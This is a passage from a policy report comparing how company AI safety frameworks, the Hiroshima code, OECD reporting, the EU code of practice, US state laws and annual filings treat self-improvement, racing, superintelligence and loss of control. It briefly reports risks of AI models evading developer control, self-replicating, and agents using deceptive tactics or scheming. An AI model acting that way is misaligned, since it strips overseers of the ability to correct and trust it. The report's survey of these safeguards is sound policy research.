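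Naver's framework commits the company to much less than its language suggests. Naver promised to look for "signs of alarm" but did not specify what would count as one or what it would do if it found one. Its firmest instruction, "Do not deploy", comes from a separate table on misuse and applies to special-purpose systems with a high need for safeguards. It is also unclear whether Naver's own models ever qualified for the quarterly checks. Naver calls its Korean-language model "hyperscale" AI, which the framework distinguishes from frontier AI and lists with an evaluation cycle of "Non-existent".

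On 7 July 2026 Naver replaced this framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which is about services such as its shopping agent. It combines three groups to protect (users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three things to protect (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). The riskiest services get an impact assessment before launch and further evaluation afterwards. Naver writes that the new version builds on the "misuse risks" in the old one, but it omits loss of control, the quarterly checks and the "Do not deploy" box. No stated level of risk rules out a launch, though a service could presumably still fail Naver's safety standards, and the board makes the final decisions.

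Signatories of the Seoul commitments may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Naver gave three reasons for its new emphasis on services: it now builds AI into all its products, it combines its own models with other companies' models, and a new Korean AI law took effect in January 2026. Its policy leader, Song Dae-seop, said in Lee (2026), *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, that the challenge is now to run services that combine many models and reach tens of millions of people. That is a good reason to add rules for services, but it doesn't explain why Naver removed loss of control from its framework, especially as the company is introducing agents that act on users' behalf.

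G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, followed the Seoul template more closely. Its plan sets capability thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, with four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security. A governance board oversees the plan. METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, helped G42 develop it.

In a February 2025 press release, G42 claimed "clear capability thresholds" for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks", but the summary on its website lists autonomous operation only as one of the "potential future additions". METR found two threat models in the full framework, biological threats and cyberattacks, so G42 seems to have overstated the framework's coverage in the press release.

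Nvidia makes the chips that most frontier developers use, and also trains its own models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) states that frontier models are "not currently under development at NVIDIA", but explains how the company would assess one. Nvidia scores each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score determines how much oversight the model needs. A frontier model would score 5 and need approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

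Nvidia then scores individual hazards with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. Scores can therefore range from 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A hazard that is very unlikely but permanent, sudden, hidden and random scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. A frequent hazard with middling values for everything else gets the same score, 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16.

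The formula also has no term for the number of people harmed, so permanent harm to one person and to a million can get the same score. This is a serious gap in a method for assessing severe risks. It would matter less for the well-defined products that Nvidia's general risk method also covers, such as a perception system for cars.

For frontier models, Nvidia lists four hazards: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. It does not list loss of control or self-improvement. However, autonomy raises a model's score, and Nvidia suggests limiting a model's ability to set its own goals or carry out long tasks, which might reduce the risk of losing control.

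### Coverage of self-improvement and loss of control

The last column below is based on what the companies published and on METR's comparison of frameworks.

| Company and year | Loss of control | Self-improvement | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, 2025 | Set aside | Set aside | Launch waits if a model does worse than earlier ones |
| Samsung, 2025 | Absent | Absent | None |
| IBM, 2025 | Absent | Absent | None |
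| Naver, 2024 | Covered | Absent | No deployment, for some misuse risks |
| Naver, 2026 | Absent | Absent | None explicit |
| G42, 2025 | Autonomy a possible addition | Absent | Covers development and deployment |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Autonomy raises the score | Absent | Covers development |

Five of the seven frontier developers addressed self-improvement in their frameworks, compared with one of the five other companies that had published frameworks. According to METR, in December 2025 the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all covered AI that automates AI research or improves itself. xAI's covered loss of control, and Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. The five frameworks that addressed self-improvement contain what amounts to a paraphrase of principle 22. Their version is in some ways stronger, because a model's capability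 triggers the duty, which falls on the company.

The exception among the smaller developers is Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Its plan, the *AGI Readiness Policy*, covers automated AI research and models that replicate on their own. Magic was far smaller than Google or Meta but hoped to build similar systems. What a company plans to build may therefore matter as much as its current distance from the frontier, although one start-up is weak evidence.

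### SaferAI's scores

In SaferAI's assessment of all 12 published frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored each one on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process, with each of these four areas counting for a quarter of the total. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

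The median score was 18%, and no company scored above 50% in any of the four areas. A company that copied the best available provision for every criterion would score only 51%.

| Group | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, xAI 16% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Other developers | G42 24%, Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 13.8% | 11% |

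Scores do fall with distance from the frontier. When each frontier developer is paired with each other company, the frontier developer scores higher in 29 of the 35 pairs. xAI and Nvidia tie in one pair, and G42 scores higher in the other five. But Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 may have scored well because the advice was good, because it knew what the assessors valued, or both. Without G42, the smaller developers' mean score is about 11%, half that of the frontier group.

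The gap is wider if we count the companies that published nothing suitable. At the end of 2025, all seven frontier developers had a framework, and five of the 13 other signatories did. METR listed 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having none, along with IBM and Samsung.

These scores measure companies' documents rather than their practice. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits), despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward having a process whether or not it works, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is far too high. One researcher scored each area before others reviewed the results, so the agreement between independent scorers is unknown.

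Some individual scores look harsh. Cohere explained at some length why it left out certain risks, yet only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got more than 10% for justifying their exclusions. Cohere's argument may be wrong, but it offered more justification than most companies did. The benchmark also assumes that the company needs a plan for catastrophic risks. Cohere's 8% means that its framework would be a poor guide for a frontier developer, but it doesn't show that Cohere's products are unsafe for the businesses that buy them.

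### Changes up to December 2026

Frontier developers have revised their plans more often than other signatories. By December 2025, METR's index showed updates only from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta renamed its plan the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in version 2, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with new provisions on loss of control.

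The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

Naver made the largest known change among the smaller developers. The new version of its framework removed the parts that most resembled a frontier developer's plan, though no signatory appears to have formally withdrawn its framework. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Both train general-purpose models that the institute ranks alongside those of the leading developers, so they have less excuse than Samsung or IBM for not having a plan.

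## Do international codes and laws carry the clauses to companies outside the frontier?

The Seoul commitments have 20 signatories, all of which train AI models. Governments can also reach ordinary companies through voluntary codes, which almost any organisation can follow, and laws, which apply whether or not a company agrees to them. The operator of the Paris metro and a South Korean preparatory school have submitted reports under one such code. The laws cover far fewer organisations. Only the clause on self-improving AI, one of the three, has a clear counterpart in any of these codes or laws, and the version with the firmest duties applies to a handful of developers.

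### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in late 2023, a few months after the first companies signed the White House commitments. The code contains 11 voluntary actions. The first is to find and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and it lists risks that organisations "commit to devote attention to" as appropriate.

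One item on the list is the risk from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The first part nearly matches the White House item on self-replication. The G7 added models that train other models, and such a model could be improving its successors, which is part of what Asilomar's principle 22 covers. The G7 also added a commitment to "assess and adopt mitigation measures" for the listed risks, whereas a White House signatory could stop at testing and reporting. With these additions, the item just about counts as a paraphrase of principle 22, although it omits the rapid growth that principle 22 mentions, replaces "strict" control with mitigation, and lets each organisation decide whether the item is relevant to it.

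The code does not mention loss of control or superintelligence. The passages closest to loss of control concern an AI system's capacity to control physical systems, and an event that starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Either could follow from a loss of control, but a hacker or an ordinary software fault could also cause them. On racing, the code says organisations should set up or join mechanisms for shared safety standards. Like the White House commitment, which uses almost the same words, it does not mention competition.

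Under the G7 code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", a prohibition that the White House commitments lack. The prohibition could apply to a self-improving system or a biased hiring tool. But the code doesn't define "substantial" and, unlike the later Seoul commitments, doesn't require companies to decide in advance what they would consider too dangerous.

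Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* interpreted the items on self-replication and weapons as "a tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. That is a lot to infer from two items on a list that also includes privacy and bias. At the Seoul summit the following May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU singled out a narrower group of companies. Their *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) supported the Hiroshima code in general, then recognised "the particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and noted the Seoul commitments in that context.

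### From the code to a questionnaire

The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire for organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI. The OECD publishes the answers under each organisation's name but warns readers that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them.

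The clause on self-replication is coded as dropped at this step. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions, including how an organisation defines "unreasonable risks", how it tests its models, and how it works with others on "systemic risks". The OECD asked specifically about bias, privacy, copyright and the theft of model weights, but not about self-replication, models that train other models, or weapons. An organisation that wanted to report on self-replication would have to raise the subject itself.

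The OECD may have made this omission because it wanted questions that very different organisations could answer. Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain it, since *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SaferAI among the organisations that helped to shape the questionnaire.

### Three reports from companies far from the frontier

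Asked how it defines AI risk, TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, writes mainly about data governance, trust and ethics in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Its AI projects go through a "Data Enablement Plan", which combines checks on privacy, security and responsible AI. Some also go through "purple teaming", in which developers and colleagues from other fields attack a system together and then fix the problems they find. The company also measures how often a system rejects a query. These methods suit the main product in the report, a tool that answers customers' support questions.

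The OECD also asked how TELUS works with others to reduce risks, "in particular systemic risks". TELUS cited an annual publication on what thousands of people think about AI and its signing of Canada's voluntary code. A survey of public opinion does not reduce systemic risk in any usual sense of the term, though it may help a company choose which products to build.

Fujitsu, a Japanese IT company, answered the same questions as a matter of quality control. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company writes that it focuses on "ethical biases and vulnerability risks". It has a scanner that checks language models for more than 7,700 vulnerabilities and a second tool that blocks attacks. On systemic risks, Fujitsu replied that it had built AI risk assessments into its worldwide quality assurance processes and that its divisions cooperate on them. It also writes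 that it regards AI risks as "quality issues", which makes sense for a company that delivers systems to business customers, since a biased or insecure system is a defective product. It is harder to describe a developer's inability to control its model as a defect in one customer's order.

TELUS Digital is a TELUS business that sells customer service and IT services. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it keeps an inventory of every tool that involves AI, and its governance staff assess each one using the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Those categories depend mostly on what people use a system for, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk but a spam filter is not. A company that sorts its tools this way has no obvious place to record that the model behind one of them could copy itself.

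TELUS and Fujitsu do not mention self-replication, self-improvement or loss of control in their answers on identifying risks. The OECD hadn't asked about these, so it would be unfair to call the omission evasion. The term "systemic risk" is also ambiguous. In finance it means a failure that spreads from one institution to others, while in EU law on AI it means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, including Fujitsu, and many found the intent of some questions unclear. They were also unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies, and companies that both develop and use AI did not know which role to answer for.

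### The OECD's analysis of the reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analysed the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations that develop "highly capable models" had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks. The summary also mentions a "small number" of organisations that were exploring security concerns about AGI. Smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and told clients about them in contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

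Company size probably doesn't explain this divide. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 24 reports by late November 2025, 18 of them from enterprises with at least 250 employees. TELUS and Fujitsu are very large companies, yet their answers resemble what the OECD found among smaller developers. Distance from the frontier fits the two reports better than size does.

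The evidence is still thin because the OECD's summary gives no figures for how many organisations had thresholds or mentioned AGI. The reports are also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that they ranged from 9 to 60 pages and that several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable". They also found that eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use).

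Companies would like the reports to stay hard to rank. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The OECD summarised the participants' general view as a worry that rankings could "penalise honesty" and discourage organisations from reporting. The worry is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits to having no plan for a severe risk would look worse than one that never reported. But if nobody checks or compares the reports, a company also has little to lose by giving a vague answer.

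### Version 2.0 of the questionnaire

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to use it, including the advertising company Criteo and the online fashion retailer Zalando.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is closer to the frontier developers' frameworks. Respondents can tick a box to report that they have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities". The next question is how the organisation decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", and a footnote cites the Seoul commitments as one model. The OECD recommends this part of the form to deployers as well as developers, so a transport operator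 now gets a question that originally concerned companies training the most powerful models.

A respondent that has not set a threshold can describe its general policies and decision criteria instead. On cybersecurity, it can also tick a box stating that its responsibilities "are delegated contractually to model or infrastructure providers". That is often true and useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the provider does the work.

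The new questions about AI agents are probably the most relevant for ordinary companies. The OECD asks whether an organisation can interrupt an agent's actions, override its permission to use tools or withdraw its authority, and whether it assesses risks from agents interacting with one another. These questions extend a form of the concern about loss of control to companies that don't train models. The hazards are usually smaller, such as unwanted purchases or deleted files, so a coder comparing the questions with a frontier developer's policy would mark them as reframed. But a retailer can act on them, while it can do very little about a laboratory's self-improving model. The questions on risk still do not mention self-replication.

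According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports, five of them from frontier developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). The OECD had published another 35 in 2026 by 19 November, only four of them from frontier developers. Frontier developers therefore account for a smaller share of the reports, even as the questions focus more on frontier concerns. In the 2025 reports, a company could answer every question without mentioning severe risks, so the new answers will be better evidence of what ordinary companies think about them.

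### The EU's code of practice

The EU copied the Hiroshima wording into a recital of its 2024 AI Act. Recitals explain a law but create no duties. This one lists risks identified by "international approaches", including models that self-replicate or train other models. The binding duties are in the Act's articles, and the strictest apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation.

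A common approximation shows how high this threshold is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, about the size of IBM's Granite 3.0, takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12), or roughly 5.8 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold, so that model falls within the group.

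In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. The safety chapter lists four risks that these providers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement, self-replication and the autonomous development of AI among the possible sources.

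A signatory may go ahead with a covered model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This rule restates principle 22 but has a clearer trigger, names who is responsible and sets a condition for stopping. The code overlaps considerably with frontier developers' existing plans, and METR included guidance from it in its December 2025 comparison of those plans. The safety chapter contains no version of principle 5 on racing or principle 23 on superintelligence.

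In August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission listed 26 signatories of the full code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, bringing the total to 27 companies. Seven of them had plausibly trained a model above the threshold: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The other 20 probably had no model that the safety chapter covered. They included IBM, ServiceNow (business software) and Fastweb (Italian telecoms).

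When these companies sign the full code, only the chapters on transparency and copyright affect them in practice. These chapters require them to document their general-purpose models, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Even these chapters have no practical effect on a signatory that offers no general-purpose model of its own. Adapting another company's model rarely changes this, because under the Commission's guidelines the adapter normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

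However, signing the code does commit a company to future obligations. Cohere signed it, although its own framework sets aside risks such as self-replication and has no trigger for reconsidering them. If Cohere trains a model above the EU threshold, it will have to assess loss of control. The Act would require it to assess systemic risks even if it had not signed, as it does for Meta, which refused to sign. The code mainly adds detail about what that assessment should include and a recognised way to show compliance.

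### Canada's code and the New Delhi commitments

Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, from September 2023, covers companies further down the supply chain, with separate duties for developers and for "managers", the companies that put a system into operation. Its six principles are accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. Signatories agree to assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use, and to monitor systems after release. Those duties are broad enough to include self-replication if a company considers it foreseeable, but the code contains none of the three clauses.

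The passage closest to principle 5 calls for companies to share information and best practices on risk management with firms in "complementary roles". For TELUS, these would be the developers that supply its models or the businesses that use its services. Cooperation with suppliers and customers is useful for safety, but principle 5 is about cooperation with rivals.

The company commitments from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 have the word "frontier" in their title. The notes in the OECD's second questionnaire describe the first commitment as publishing anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that others can study its economic effects, and the second as testing models in a range of languages and cultural contexts, especially under-represented ones. Neither commitment contains any of the three clauses, though testing in more languages could reveal safety failures that tests in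 English miss.

The OECD added both commitments to its questionnaire within about three months of the summit. It has still not added the line on self-replication from the Hiroshima code, which dates from 2023 and which the questionnaire exists to monitor. Companies can easily answer questions about usage statistics and languages, and governments that want more people to benefit from AI clearly want the results. Few respondents could say much about self-replication. The choice is understandable, but it means the scheme collects more evidence on the newer and less dangerous subjects.

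### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

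The last of these causes describes loss of control in ordinary legal language. The definition does not include self-improvement, so a model that speeds up its maker's research a hundredfold poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless someone can foresee it leading to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also consider how they use their models internally, including the chance that a model gets around oversight. A risk from automated AI research would most likely come up there.

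SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework. A smaller company that trains a model above California's threshold must still report serious incidents and publish some information about the model.

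New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 concerned "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to produce frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

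Illinois's SB 315 is similar in approach and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of the voluntary texts goes this far. IBM's spokesperson objected to this kind of requirement in 2024, although the audits would apply to IBM only if it trained a far larger model.

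### Which companies the clauses reach

| Text | Organisations it reaches | Self-improvement or self-replication | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Any that choose to follow it | Paraphrased, narrowly | Absent |
| OECD questionnaire, 2025 | Developers and deployers that volunteer | Dropped | Absent |
| OECD questionnaire, 2026 | The same, with more small firms | Dropped | Reframed as control of agents |
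| Canada's code, 2023 | Developers and managers that sign | Dropped | Absent |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Companies that sign | Dropped | Absent |
| EU safety chapter, 2025 | Developers above 10^25 operations | Paraphrased | Covered |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Dropped | Covered if the harm is large enough |

So far, laws have required only the largest developers to address these hazards. The EU and California both use a model's training compute as the first test of who is covered, which excludes almost every company that uses AI and most that train it. The Hiroshima code's clause on self-replication could have reached many more companies, but the OECD left it out of the form that organisations fill in. If an ordinary company is now asked about controlling AI, the question is most likely to be about its own agents.

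This division puts the duties on the companies that can do something about the hazard. Only the company that trains a model can decide how to train it or whether to stop, so a duty on Criteo to control recursive self-improvement would achieve nothing. But compute is an imperfect way to identify the right companies, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less of it. A model could one day be able to improve its successors and still fall below both thresholds. Only the Commission's power to designate models would then bring it into the strictest group.

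The same reasoning doesn't explain why the race clause, the one best suited to ordinary companies, has no legal force for any company. The clause applies to developers at any distance from the frontier, but none of these laws or codes requires competing companies to cooperate on safety standards. The Hiroshima code comes closest by calling for shared standards. Competition law may partly explain the lack of a requirement, since it limits what rivals can agree on.

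## How do companies use the same terms with investors and customers?

Listed companies usually have to tell investors about serious risks to their business, and most large US companies now include AI among them. By contrast, no law requires rival companies to cooperate on AI safety. Companies also use words from the three clauses to describe their goals and products. A company may give a word such as "superintelligence" a new meaning, or may use it only as exaggeration to sell something. It may also use an ordinary word, such as "race", without thinking about AI safety at all.

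### AI risks in annual reports

US public companies file an annual report called a 10-K, which includes a section on the most significant risks to the company or its securities. According to the Autonomy Institute (2025), this section is meant both to warn investors about real threats and to shield the company from liability. Leaving out an important risk can lead to a lawsuit or a fine, so companies have reason to list even risks they don't expect to occur.

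Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched over 30,000 of these filings for AI keywords, then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages from the annual reports of 1,362 UK listed companies. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) covers the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied annual reports, policies and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 more drawn at random from the next 900.

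| Study | Documents | Share mentioning AI risk | Most common risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Over 30,000 US filings | 4% of companies for 2020, 43% for 2024 | Legal and competitive |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 filings | 12% of companies in 2023, 72% in 2025 | Reputation (38%), cybersecurity (20%) |
| Jaworski and Sutton | 9,821 UK annual reports | 2.8% of reports in 2020, 41.2% in 2025 | Competitive (27.4%), cybersecurity (25.7%), operational (24.2%) |
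| Saeri and colleagues | 539 documents from 200 companies | 68% of the largest 100, about 38% of the largest 1,000 | Discrimination (41% of the largest 100), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud (29%) |

The Conference Board based its 72% on filings available by mid-August 2025. It later put the 2025 figure at 83%, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

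Far more companies mention AI risk than explain it. Jaworski and Sutton called a disclosure substantive if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Of the 643 UK reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, they rated 67 as substantive, or 4.3% of all reports that year. Their figures for individual types of risk are less certain. When they compared the model's labels for risk types with a human reader's, on average only a third of the labels chosen by either were chosen by both, so the order of the top three types means little.

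### The three clauses in these studies

Jaworski and Sutton sorted risks into ten types, none of which is loss of control. To check for gaps, they had a model label 100 passages in its own words. It succeeded on 96, and all the labels fitted the ten types. Even if those 96 were a random sample and none concerned loss of control, up to about 3% of all AI risk passages could still concern it, because a sample of that size would miss a topic found in 3% of passages about 5% of the time. The researchers also merged 107 different labels by hand, so a rare one about control could have ended up under "operational".

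The categories that Saeri and colleagues used are closer to the three clauses:

- Power centralisation, in which those who control advanced AI gain too much power, is the hazard in principle 23 on superintelligence. None of the 200 companies acknowledged it.
- Competitive dynamics, or racing at the expense of safety, is the hazard in principle 5. None of the largest 100 companies acknowledged it, and one of the other 100 did.
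- Dangerous capabilities include AI development and self-proliferation, so this category covers much of principle 22 on self-improvement. Four of the largest 100 acknowledged it, and none of the others.

At least two of those four companies, Alphabet and Amazon, are frontier developers. The passages the researchers reprint come from their safety frameworks rather than their annual reports. In a related survey, 272 experts judged these three risks among the five likely to do the most severe harm by 2030.

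None of the four studies reports how many companies used the words "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "loss of control". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues included "AGI" among their keywords but combined the results with those for other AI terms. They found no mention of dangerous capabilities in the 50 filings they read closely, ten of which came from the largest US technology companies. The evidence that ordinary companies leave these subjects out of their annual reports is therefore fairly strong but indirect. It is weaker evidence of what managers believe, because a 10-K covers risks to one company, and a disaster that affected everyone might seem out of place there.

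### What ordinary companies tell investors

The filings that Saeri and colleagues quote mostly describe familiar business problems that AI makes worse. PepsiCo warns that generative AI may help attackers "enhance existing or create new malware". Hilton and the security firm Fortinet both warn, in the same words, that AI can generate "content that appears correct but is factually inaccurate".

The filings of JPMorgan Chase for 2024 and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for 2025 overlap even more. Both say that increasingly sophisticated AI "poses a greater risk of identity fraud, as malicious actors may exploit" it, and both then mention convincing false identities. Coinbase may have copied the sentence, or lawyers may have supplied both companies with similar text. Either way, a warning can spread between filings without each company assessing its own exposure. The warning may still be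 accurate, since identity fraud is a real danger for both companies.

The US bank PNC comes somewhat closer to the question of human control. It warns that bad data can mislead automated tools, and that "humans in some cases are better able than highly automated tools" to notice. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it concerns mistakes that a person could catch and correct, not the worry that people may be unable to correct a superintelligent system.

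Only IBM and Alphabet, among the 200 companies, acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. IBM's guide to AI agents lists the danger of an agent "using deceptive tactics to achieve the goal" and developing a capacity for scheming. This is surprising because IBM objected in 2024 to what it saw as unscientific talk of existential risk. But IBM can expect agents to deceive their users without expecting a catastrophe, so a company's dislike of the phrase "existential risk" is a poor guide to whether it recognises the behaviour behind it. The guide is for people who build and use agents, who need that detail more than most investors do.

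### Racing as a reason to move faster

Under Principle 5, competition is dangerous because it tempts developers to skimp on safety. Companies warn investors about a different danger, losing to competitors. Fortune (2024) quotes Netflix's annual report on what could happen "if our competitors gain an advantage by using such technologies". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies worried about the huge investments needed to stay ahead in AI, while others feared losing market share or adopting AI too slowly.

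A company that fears unsafe racing should slow down or agree on standards with its rivals, while one that fears falling behind should speed up. The IT services company Cognizant comes close to describing this conflict when it tells investors that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and can be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins". A company under pressure might do less safety testing to avoid these costs.

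Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch supplier of information and software to professionals, was the only company in the study by Saeri and colleagues that described unsafe racing. In an e-book on responsible AI, it wrote that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive. This wording is very close to the "corner-cutting" in principle 5, though the quoted passage contains no duty to cooperate. The passage also works as marketing, because customers worried about careless vendors may prefer one that raises the problem.

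The estimate that 0.9% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge this risk is based entirely on one sentence from Wolters Kluwer. Each company in the random sample represents nine of the 1,000, or 0.9%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 4.9%. Even 4.9% is far below the 27.4% of UK reports in 2025 that mentioned AI as a strategic or competitive risk.

The evidence is therefore strong that companies usually present competition in AI as a reason to hurry. They are using a common idea independently, not rewriting principle 5. Companies were warning investors about competitors long before anyone wrote AI principles, and they would probably have used the same language about AI without the Asilomar conference. These warnings can still weaken the safety clause, because investors who read every year about the danger of falling behind are likely to press for speed.

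### Superintelligence as a goal

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor and one of OpenAI's largest backers, uses "artificial super intelligence" (ASI) in nearly its original sense. In its annual report, SoftBank (2025) predicts that AI will far surpass "human wisdom" within ten years, and describes its mission as "to realize ASI for the evolution of humanity". Its founder, Masayoshi Son, has described ASI as 10,000 times as capable as humans, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider* (2025). That number is best taken as emphasis, since there is no accepted scale for comparing minds this way.

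SoftBank has changed the purpose of the word more than its meaning. Its mission refers to humanity, as principle 23 does, but *CEO Message* (Son, 2026) sets out a plan to become "the No. 1 Platform Provider" by leading in four areas, which the annual report lists as chips, robots, data centres and energy. Son compared the position he wanted with those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which Free Malaysia Today describes as benefiting from a "winner takes all" dynamic. The prospect of winning such a market gives SoftBank's shareholders a reason to invest, but it also makes unsafe racing more likely.

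The ASI mission has not replaced SoftBank's older one. SoftBank's *Who We Are* (2026) still lists "Information Revolution—Happiness for Everyone" as the company's "unchanging" mission. The newer goal may last, or it may be the current version of a promise SoftBank has always made about the latest technology.

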